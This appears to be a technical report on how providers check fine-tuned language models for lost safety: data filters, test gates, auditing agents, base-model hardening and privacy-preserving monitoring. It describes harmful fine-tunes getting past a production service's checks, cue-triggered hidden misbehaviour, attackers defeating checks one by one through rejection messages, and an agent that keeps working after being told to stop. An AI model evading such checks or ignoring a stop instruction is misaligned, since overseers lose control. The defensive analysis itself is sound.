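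The filters fail because they measure the text, whereas the damage depends on how the text changes the weights. Let L_safety be the model's loss on safe answers, which is low when it makes refusals probable, and let g_safety be the gradient of that loss. If g_z is the gradient for a training example z and η is the learning rate, one small training step on z changes the safety loss by approximately

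ΔL_safety ≈ −η (g_safety · g_z)

If the safety loss has gradient g_safety = (3, 0), a training example has gradient g_z = (−2, 5) and the learning rate is η = 0.1, a training step on that example raises the safety loss by 0.6. An example with gradient (2, 5) would lower it by the same amount. The safety gradient and the example's gradient both depend on the model as well as the text, so the same file can damage one model but not another. Springer and colleagues found that the same 100 mathematics problems made a Qwen model much more harmful and left a Llama model almost unchanged. A classifier that scores only the text would give both jobs the same score.

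Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the original answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, then trained that same model on them. The resulting model was far less harmful than one trained on the original answers, although both sets of answers were benign. They conclude that the damage comes from the newness of the content, which a toxicity score doesn't measure.

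A provider could instead screen examples by their effect on the model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses gradients to trace safety loss to particular examples and removes them before training. It finds that examples with very different content can push the weights in similar directions, and lists failed tool calls and direct responses as possible sources of damage. *DataShield* measures how far each example shifts the model along a direction associated with compliance.

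With this kind of filtering, the customer loses training data. Removing 10% of the insurer's file, for instance, would delete 1,000 conversations. Filtering also may not be enough, since *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that even the benign examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety did about as much damage as the rest.

### How often an unsafe model passes the gate

A gate tests the finished model directly, so it can detect damage that doesn't show in the training file. But it uses a limited number of prompts, and chance affects the result.

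OpenAI and Microsoft don't publish the size of their tests or their thresholds. Suppose that a gate uses 100 prompts in each category and blocks any model that fails more than five. If p is the model's true failure rate, meaning the share of all such prompts that it would answer unacceptably, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 5

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k prompts fail. At a true rate of 8%, the sum is about 0.18.

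| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 98.5% |
| 3% | 92% |
| 5% | 62% |
| 8% | 18% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 15% | 0.2% |

The gate therefore blocks very bad models reliably but is unreliable near its limit. A model that fails 8% of prompts, well over the intended 5%, still passes almost one time in five. If its owner reran the job after each rejection and every test were independent, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts would be 63%. With 1,000 prompts per category and a limit of 50 failures, the same model would pass less than one time in a thousand, but the provider would have to generate and score 13,000 answers across the 13 categories for every job.

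Lowering the limit would block more unsafe models, but also more acceptable ones. Even at the limit of five, a model with a true rate of 2% in each of 13 categories would fail at least one category about 18% of the time, assuming the results are independent.

Rare behaviour is almost invisible to a test of this size. If a model does something dangerous on one prompt in 10,000, the chance that it happens at all during 100 prompts is

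1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Even then, a single failure would be within the limit. The provider would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A model that handled 100,000 requests a day would show it about ten times daily. These figures assume that the test prompts resemble users' requests. If the behaviour depends on a cue that the test never includes, more prompts of the same kind won't reveal it.

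How strict a threshold is also depends on the choice of prompts. In *SafeTune*, the clinical assistant's undamaged starting model failed to refuse 13% of the requests in HarmBench and 4% of those in AdvBench. With 100 requests and a limit of five failures, that model would nearly always fail a gate built from HarmBench and would pass one built from AdvBench about four times in five. A provider therefore has to run its gate on the base model before it can choose a sensible limit. A model can also improve on one set and get worse on the other. One repair method raised the damaged assistant's refusals on HarmBench from 57.5% to 60.0% and lowered them on AdvBench from 81.5% to 76.5%.

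Corrections can damage a model, which is another reason to test the finished version. A different correction, applied at full strength, left the assistant refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and cut its medical score to 20.7%. A test of the finished model would catch a failure of that size.

### The same data can produce different scores

The calculation above treats the true failure rate as fixed. Fraser and colleagues examined how much a model's safety score changes when someone repeats the training or the test. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B for five epochs on Dolly and Alpaca, saving the model after every epoch. They repeated each job with five random seeds, which determine the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Together with the experiment on self-written answers, this produced 150 checkpoints. They then gave each model the 440 harmful requests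 in SORRY-Bench and used an automated judge to calculate the share it fulfilled.

In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned for four epochs on Dolly scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, with identical data and settings. Repeating the test on the same model also gave different scores, which generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

Sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, also affected the results. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Llama was more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, while temperature made no clear difference to Mistral. A check run only at zero could therefore underestimate the harm in ordinary use. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing all the generation settings that users can choose.

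In one study, longer training increased the harm or left it unchanged. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, later saw harm rise and then fall in other models. A result for one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of how harmful the next will be.

With a fixed threshold, these differences can lead to opposite verdicts. Scores of 0.73 and 0.82 are both far above any limit that a provider would set, but near the limit a much smaller difference can change the verdict. Suppose that one seed gives the insurer a model with a true failure rate of 3% and another seed gives it one with a rate of 8%. The illustrative gate would pass the first model 92% of the time and the second 18% of the time. The provider therefore can't apply the verdict on one model to a rerun of the same training file.

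Models that have not been fine-tuned also respond inconsistently to the same harmful prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models, 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge classified each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance, and the classification changed at least once on 18–28% of the prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classification of a single answer matched the one from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. The instability was concentrated in unclear cases. In Llama's results, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, whereas none of the 15 self-harm requests were, so the same number of prompts would measure some categories much better than others. Some of the changes were only between refusal and partial compliance, and some came from the judge.

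*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated a 100-prompt safety test five times on each of six models and found standard deviations of up to 4.8 percentage points. The prompts included text designed to defeat refusals, which probably made the models less consistent than they would be on plain requests. Even so, a provider with a five-point limit should expect some verdicts to change if it repeats a test of that size.

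The judge can also misclassify answers. If it wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, a safe model would fail the illustrative gate 38% of the time in each category. The errors could also affect some customers more than others. An insurer that had trained its model to return only a claims code might fail a gate, because the classifier that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used often labeled single-letter answers unsafe. Models trained with Alpaca write ordinary sentences, but a judge of refusals and a judge of harmful content still gave inconsistent results on them.

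Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. On average, the fine-tuned versions complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. The researchers took this as an encouraging sign that OpenAI had built in safeguards, though they couldn't tell whether those acted during or after training. However, some of the fine-tuned models' harmful answers were worse than the original's. A version trained on Dolly, which had passed OpenAI's safety check, produced a threat to kill someone for voting, and the researchers saw nothing comparable from the original. A check that only counts failures doesn't measure how severe they are.

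### Reports from OpenAI's customers

In 2025, a customer reported on OpenAI's forum that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini had passed OpenAI's safety evaluations, but that a new job with the same dataset, seed and settings had failed them (*Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*). The customer said that the data consisted of requests to analyse data and plans for doing so. OpenAI replied that it had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and suggested retrying after a day or two.

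This is one customer's account, and the reply doesn't explain what went wrong. OpenAI might have changed the test, the model might have been close to a threshold, or the software might have malfunctioned.

Other customers did report malfunctions. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, several said the evaluation had stopped with an error after training. They received the same reply, and when one asked for a release note about the fix, the OpenAI representative had no further information. A 2026 post, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, describes three jobs in which the evaluation failed after three attempts. By these accounts, the errors delayed harmless models, which is inconvenient but safer than releasing untested ones.

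### An agent that audits the whole job

A standard gate gives every model the same prompts, whatever was in its training file. Egler and colleagues tested a more flexible approach, in which a language model agent investigates the fine-tuning job and assigns it a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent had access to the customer's file, the base model and the fine-tuned model. It was Claude Sonnet 4, prompted for the task without further training.

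The agent could choose among several tools and use them in any order:

- It could read individual training examples.
- It could request a summary of the whole file, which a smaller model produced by working through it in pieces.
- It could put the same question to both models and compare the answers.
- It could run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the same set that Qi and colleagues wrote, either as it stood or adapted to something it had noticed in the file.
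- It could write and run code.

For example, if the agent found an unusual system prompt throughout a file, it could repeat the benchmark with that prompt. A standard gate can't do this because its designers don't know what the next customer will upload.

The researchers trained 13 models through OpenAI's service, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight reproduced published attacks or harmful datasets, including the identity-shifting conversations and the insecure code described earlier. Harmful fine-tuned models therefore got past the safeguards of a production service. The other five used benign data: Alpaca, HelpSteer, protein descriptions, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

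For each combination of tools, Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits per model, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones. A job is flagged if its risk score reaches a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. The table shows the share of harmful-model audits that ended in a flag at three false-alarm rates.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
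|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, both models and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| File, both models, adapted benchmark, summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Of the checks in the table, the standard benchmark is the closest to an ordinary check that a model must pass before release, and it performed poorly. Adapting the benchmark to the training file made the largest difference.

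The main result is 56.2% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is one false alarm in 100 benign audits. If the provider tolerated no false alarms, detection with the same tools would fall to 6.2%. At 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4.7%, and even that bound is optimistic because the 100 audits covered only five models.

A second, more robust version ran ten audits of the same job, passed their conclusions and transcripts to another agent, and let that agent investigate before giving the final score. Using only the file and the two models, this "super-agent" detected 49.4% of the harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

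Some of the false alarms pointed to real problems. Egler and colleagues classed a model as benign if its training data was benign, but training on Alpaca can weaken refusals, and the model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse. A provider looking for unsafe models would want to know about these flags, even though one looking only for attackers would call them mistakes. But the agent's high scores for the protein model seem to be plain errors, because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

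### Ten malicious jobs among 10,000

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, ten of them malicious, and the measured rates hold. The single agent with all its tools would flag, on average, 5.6 of the ten malicious jobs and about 100 (1%) of the 9,990 benign ones. About one flagged job in 19 would be malicious.

If the provider automatically rejected every flagged job, it would turn away roughly 100 honest customers to stop six attackers. Having a person review each flagged job would be better. At an hour each, the 106 reviews would take about three working weeks, far less time than fully assessing 10,000 models.

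The super-agent would catch 4.9 of the ten and, at its measured false-positive rate, flag no honest jobs. If that rate also comes from 100 benign audits, the true rate could be as high as 3%, and the super-agent would then flag about 300 honest jobs.

One audit using the file and both models cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average training job in the experiment cost $120. At that price, auditing 10,000 jobs would cost about $10,000. The version with all the tools costs more. The super-agent needs ten audits of each job before it starts its own, so using it on all 10,000 jobs would cost over $100,000.

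The detection rate is an average over eight attacks, and the agent found some of them much more easily than others. An attacker who knew this would choose one that it usually missed. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to mislead the agent, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. The agent doesn't depend on a particular model. Given the file and both models, it caught 16.6% when it ran on OpenAI's o3 and 20.3% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, at a 1% false-alarm rate. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and stronger models may do better.

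### What a pass supports for each kind of customer

When the insurer's ordinary file passes the classifier, the provider learns almost nothing about whether the finished model will refuse harmful requests. Passing the gate is much better evidence. The damaged clinical assistant in *SafeTune* failed to refuse 18.5% of the requests in AdvBench, and a model with that failure rate would pass the illustrative gate less than once in 10,000 tests. The provider can therefore rule out a large loss of refusals in the categories it tested, but not a smaller one. If a model passes with five failures out of 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

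A pass establishes less when an honest customer's flawed data has broad side effects. A toxicity classifier isn't designed to recognise insecure code, and emergent misalignment can leave a model's refusals intact. Adding innocent questions to the tests of the finished model would catch the more severe cases, but it would miss models like the one Dubiński and colleagues trained on a diluted file, which almost never misbehaved unless a prompt contained the right cue. An auditing agent has a better chance of catching such models because it can read the training file and look for the cue.

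Where customers may be malicious, passing the standard checks is very weak evidence that a model is safe, since the harmful models in the audit experiment had evaded those checks. Passing an audit is somewhat stronger evidence. In the example of 10,000 jobs, the single agent would clear about 9,900, of which 4.4 would be malicious. That is about one in 2,250, compared with one in 1,000 before the audit. This estimate holds only if future attackers resemble those in the experiment.

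### What the published categories leave out

A pass also covers only what the gate measures. OpenAI's 13 categories and Azure's four are all kinds of harmful content, so a gate would at most detect whether a model would answer requests about topics such as chemical syntheses. It wouldn't show whether training had taught the model to give answers that worked. OpenAI addresses some of this risk after deployment, when it can block individual users for suspicious biological or chemical activity, according to its description of its safety checks. Neither company has a separate category for large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control, two of the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice.

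Some behavior appears only over several messages. In *JMedEthicBench*, three medical models had safety scores below 4.0 by the third turn of a conversation. Azure's gate simulates a conversation, but neither company publishes how many turns its test includes. A test of single requests would miss a model that refuses at first but complies later.

The categories also don't include honesty, flattery or the quality of ordinary advice. OpenAI has a category for advice that violates its policies, but a claims model could tell policyholders that they have no right to appeal without producing any content in the other 12 categories.

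The categories also don't cover actions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* tested medical models as controllers of a robot attendant and argues that safety evaluation should be mandatory when developers build such models, because better clinical performance doesn't guarantee safer behaviour. If the insurer's model approved payments, a gate that scores text for hate and violence wouldn't measure how often the model paid fraudulent claims, so the insurer would have to test this itself.

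## How much do several measures add up to?

For the same job, a provider can screen the training file, mix in safety data, test the finished model and monitor it once customers are using it. If one measure fails, a later one may still prevent the harm.

Using several measures helps because they tend to fail on different models. A toxicity filter accepts an insurer's ordinary claims file even if training on it will weaken the model's refusals, but a test before deployment that sends the finished model harmful requests can detect the change. That test misses a model that misbehaves only after a particular cue, which monitoring may catch when a real user supplies the cue. How much the measures protect together depends on how often the same unsafe model gets past all of them.

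### Three checks that each miss one unsafe model in five

Suppose that each of three checks misses 20% of unsafe models. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If the same models get past every check, the share is still 20%, and two of the checks add nothing. The general formula for checks A, B and C is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses) × P(C misses | A and B miss)

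where the bar means "given that". If B misses half of the models that A missed, and C misses 80% of those that got past both, the result is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8%. Each check can still have an overall miss rate of 20%, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

Even a small group of models that no check can see makes a large difference. Let h be the share of unsafe models that always escape, and suppose that the checks make independent errors on the rest. To keep its overall miss rate at 20%, each check must miss a share q = (0.2 − h)/(1 − h) of the rest, and n checks together miss

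h + (1 − h)qⁿ

| Unsafe models that always escape | Missed by three checks | Missed by four checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

If 5% of unsafe models always escape the existing checks, a fourth check like the others barely helps. A check that caught half of that 5% and nothing else would reduce the total share of unsafe models that escape from 5.4% to 2.9%. Tested alone, it would look useless because it would miss 97.5% of unsafe models.

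Extra checks also turn away more honest customers. If each of three checks wrongly rejects 2% of acceptable models, and the errors are independent, 5.9% of acceptable models fail at least one.

An attacker can do better than these percentages suggest. If three independent checks each have a 20% miss rate, getting past all of them by blind guessing would take 125 attempts on average. But if detailed rejection messages reveal which check each job failed, and the attacker can fix that problem without spoiling what already works, defeating the checks one at a time takes about 15 attempts, five for each.

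### Why the same models escape

One likely reason for several measures to miss the same problem is that they rely on the same language model. Suppose a provider uses one model to choose the safety data, screen the training file and score the fine-tuned model's answers before deployment. If that model rates as acceptable answers that wrongly tell policyholders they can't appeal, the safety data won't correct the error, the filter will let examples of it through, and a fine-tuned model that repeats it will pass the final check. Using a second model for some of these steps may help less than expected, because language models from different developers often learn from similar text.

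If the provider bases every measure on the same harm categories, such as violence and hate, a model that gives ruinous financial advice can pass all of them. If the safety training data and the questions in the test a model must pass before deployment come from the same collection of prompts, the model may learn to refuse that kind of request in particular, and its test score will rise by more than its safety does.

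One measure can also make another less reliable. A training measure that lowers a model's failure rate from 15% to 8% makes the model safer, but also raises its chance of passing the illustrative gate described earlier from 0.2% to 18%. Diluting bad data had a similar effect in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, because standard questions no longer revealed the misbehaviour.

These are reasons to expect errors to coincide, but they don't show how often that happens. They suggest that a provider should collect the gate's prompts separately from its safety data and have at least one layer that checks for bad behaviour outside the common list.

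### Hardening the base model

Before any customer's job starts, a provider can train the base model to resist later damage. It does this once for all customers and doesn't need to see their data. The protection is in the weights, so it also remains after a download, but a customer who has the weights can keep training the model until the protection fails.

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined two earlier methods of this kind, Vaccine and Booster. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal features during safety training. For the features h at a given layer, the software computes the gradient g of the safety loss, which is the direction in which a small shift would most weaken the safe answer. It then adds a shift of fixed length ρ in that direction:

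h' = h + ρg / ‖g‖

With g = (3, 4) and ρ = 2, the shift is (1.2, 1.6). The model has to learn to refuse despite this shift, which should help it keep refusing when a customer's data shifts the same features.

Booster rehearses an attack on the weights. The software computes the gradient g_h of the loss on harmful examples, takes one small step of harmful training, and computes the gradient again at the new point, where it is g̃_h. It then restores the original weights and updates them with

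g_final = g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

where g_s is the gradient of the safety loss and λ sets the strength of the added term. That term steers the model towards weights from which a harmful step makes little progress. In the hybrid, VaccineBooster, the software computes g_s with the shifted features, so each update includes both defences. A step costs about four times as much as ordinary safety training, but customers' jobs cost no more than before.

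The researchers gave Llama-2-7B three epochs of safety training with each method, then trained each version for one epoch on 500 harmful examples. Before this attack, every version refused all ten test requests. The researchers also scored the answers with OpenAI's moderation tool, where lower is safer.

| Hardening method | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 3 of 10 | 0.411 |
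| Booster only | 5 of 10 | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 2 of 10 | 0.315 |
| VaccineBooster, repeat run | 4 of 10 | 0.329 |

The hybrid's answers had the lowest moderation scores, but in the main run it refused less often than either method alone. Akram and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which Vaccine's shifts make the content milder and Booster preserves explicit refusals. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 4 did lower the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, with four refusals at both settings. The evidence on refusals is much weaker, because two refusals out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and five out of ten with 19% to 81%. There were also twice as many refusals in the repeat run, which used identical settings.

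The experiment also had no unhardened model for comparison, so it can't show how much any of the three methods helped. In the longer test by Lu and colleagues, Vaccine and Booster each gave only slight protection. Because the attack file contained only harmful examples, the results don't show whether a hardened model would still refuse harmful requests after the insurer's job, or learn that job as well as an unhardened one.

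A hardened model is a new base model, so the provider has to assess it in full. One assessment for thousands of customer versions is reasonable if the hardening works.

### Monitoring a model in use

After deployment, classifiers can score each prompt and answer, and the provider can look for patterns in an account's activity. Some systems block a harmful answer before the user sees it. Others review traffic afterwards, and the provider then warns the customer or suspends the account.

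AWS may run classifiers on the prompts and answers of both standard and fine-tuned models on Amazon Bedrock. It uses the results to find recurring violations, without human review of the content, and may share the results with the base model's developer. If AWS detects a likely violation, it may ask the customer to explain and can suspend a customer who doesn't respond or won't comply.

Monitoring examines the prompts people actually send, which no gate can do. In the earlier example, a gate would almost certainly miss a rare behaviour that appears about ten times a day in use. A monitoring classifier that recognised only half of those cases would still have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one on the first day, if its errors were independent. Monitoring can also detect changes that happen after the gate, such as a new system prompt or a new group of users. And it can connect requests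 that look harmless separately, as when someone splits a dangerous project into small technical questions and spreads them over several accounts.

Monitoring misses the same harms as the gate if it uses the same categories, and it can also act too late. If an alert takes six hours to reach a person, a model with 100,000 requests a day will have handled another 25,000 by then. An alert may still help recover a payment that the insurer's model wrongly approved, but suspending an account doesn't take back an answer that gave someone the missing step for a weapon. When one answer is enough to cause the harm, only a filter that acts before delivery can help, and it has to recognise that answer the first time. If the host lets customers download the weights, they can run the model without the filter.

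### Monitoring without keeping the data

Many businesses don't want a provider to keep their prompts. OpenAI stores monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but eligible customers can choose Zero Data Retention, under which it doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the safety systems compatible with that option evaluate each interaction separately, so they can miss someone who repeatedly probes the safeguards, or an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

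OpenAI previewed a remedy, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. Prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software examines related interactions together. If it finds signs of misuse, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but not the content. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it, and can share the content with OpenAI in an appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

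When OpenAI announced the system, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders couldn't check its central claim until a promised white paper appeared. OpenAI's documentation now cites a technical white paper and describes two forms of the system. In one, customers set up their own storage. In the other, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw Zero Data Retention for particular customers and models, and to let staff read flagged content, when needed to investigate or prevent severe risks.

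The rollout began in September for a small group of companies, with no date for a wider launch, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). In late November, OpenAI began testing a companion system, Private Inference, which would hide prompts from OpenAI even while the model processes them.

Anthropic has done something similar. It had required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). In November 2026, it prepared to let customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of sophisticated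 attacks. Both the customer and Anthropic receive any alert, but only the customer can see the conversations that triggered it. Because the software scans stored conversations, it finds an attack only after the model has answered.

These designs work better with a customer like the insurer than with a malicious one. The insurer can look up the conversation behind an alert and discover that its model no longer refuses something it used to refuse. A malicious customer receives the same details, learns from them what the software detected, and has no reason to share the evidence with the provider. The provider can still act on the alert's category and severity, but these may not be enough to tell whether a user misbehaved or the customer's training damaged the model. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, lists appeals, incidents and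 software updates among their difficulties.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning jobs themselves aren't eligible for Zero Data Retention or either form of Private Safety Processing, and OpenAI keeps their data until the customer deletes it.

### Comparing and combining defences

Researchers rarely test defences under the same conditions. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, reviewed 24 recent methods and found that more than 60% were tested on a combination of datasets used for no other method. Their toolkit runs different defences on the same data with the same metrics.

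To demonstrate this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with rank-8 LoRA adapters on seven datasets, including Alpaca, Dolly and school mathematics problems. Each dataset came in a clean version and versions with 5% and 30% harmful examples. They compared ordinary LoRA with Vaccine and with Lisa, the method that alternates between the customer's data and safety data. On AdvBench, they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful.

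The best method depended on how much of the data was harmful. On clean data, ordinary LoRA and Vaccine gave harmful-response rates of 12–25%, while Lisa's reached 39%. When 30% of the examples in Alpaca were harmful, the rate was 18.6% for Lisa and 38.5% for the other two. Across the datasets, the rate rose from 13% on clean data to over 62% at the highest level of contamination for ordinary LoRA, and from 17% to 49% for Lisa. General knowledge scores stayed near 46% for both. On these figures, Lisa would protect against a contaminated file but might leave the insurer worse off than having no defence.

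Hossain and colleagues tested each defence alone, so their results can't show whether Vaccine followed by Lisa would do better than either. Akram and colleagues combined two defences, but both act on the base model. They suggested adding an output filter but didn't test one. Neither study measured the joint failure rate of a whole pipeline, from the file check to monitoring.

To measure the combined effect, a provider could collect training files that produce unsafe models under ordinary fine-tuning and send each one through the full pipeline. Running every check, even after an earlier one had rejected the job, would also show which checks miss the same files. If none of about 375 files got through, the provider could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that fewer than 0.8% of such files do. Training would cost about $45,000 at $120 a job, the average in the audits by Egler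 and colleagues. Confirming which of the resulting models were unsafe would probably cost far more.

### When an earlier result no longer applies

A provider that changes its base model has to repeat nearly all its measurements, because the same correction can behave differently on different models. Safe LoRA, for example, repaired Gemma but failed on Llama at the same threshold. Hardening also changes the base model, so a provider that adds a hardened model to an existing pipeline can't multiply the benefit of hardening by the miss rates measured on the old model.

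A new training method can also require the provider to train on the test files again with that method, even when the base model stays the same. Results for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA don't carry over to full fine-tuning or to reinforcement learning.

Giving a model access to new tools can make earlier test results obsolete even if its weights stay the same, as when the insurer lets its model approve payments. The provider then needs new tests, and perhaps a monitor that checks transactions as well as text.

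When only the test set changes, the provider can run the new prompts on the models it already has, but the old and new miss rates aren't comparable. A test set becomes less useful if the provider keeps adjusting its safety data until the score improves, or if the prompts leak and attackers train against them.

A newly published attack can invalidate the joint result even if the provider's pipeline hasn't changed, because the 375 files no longer represent what malicious customers will upload.
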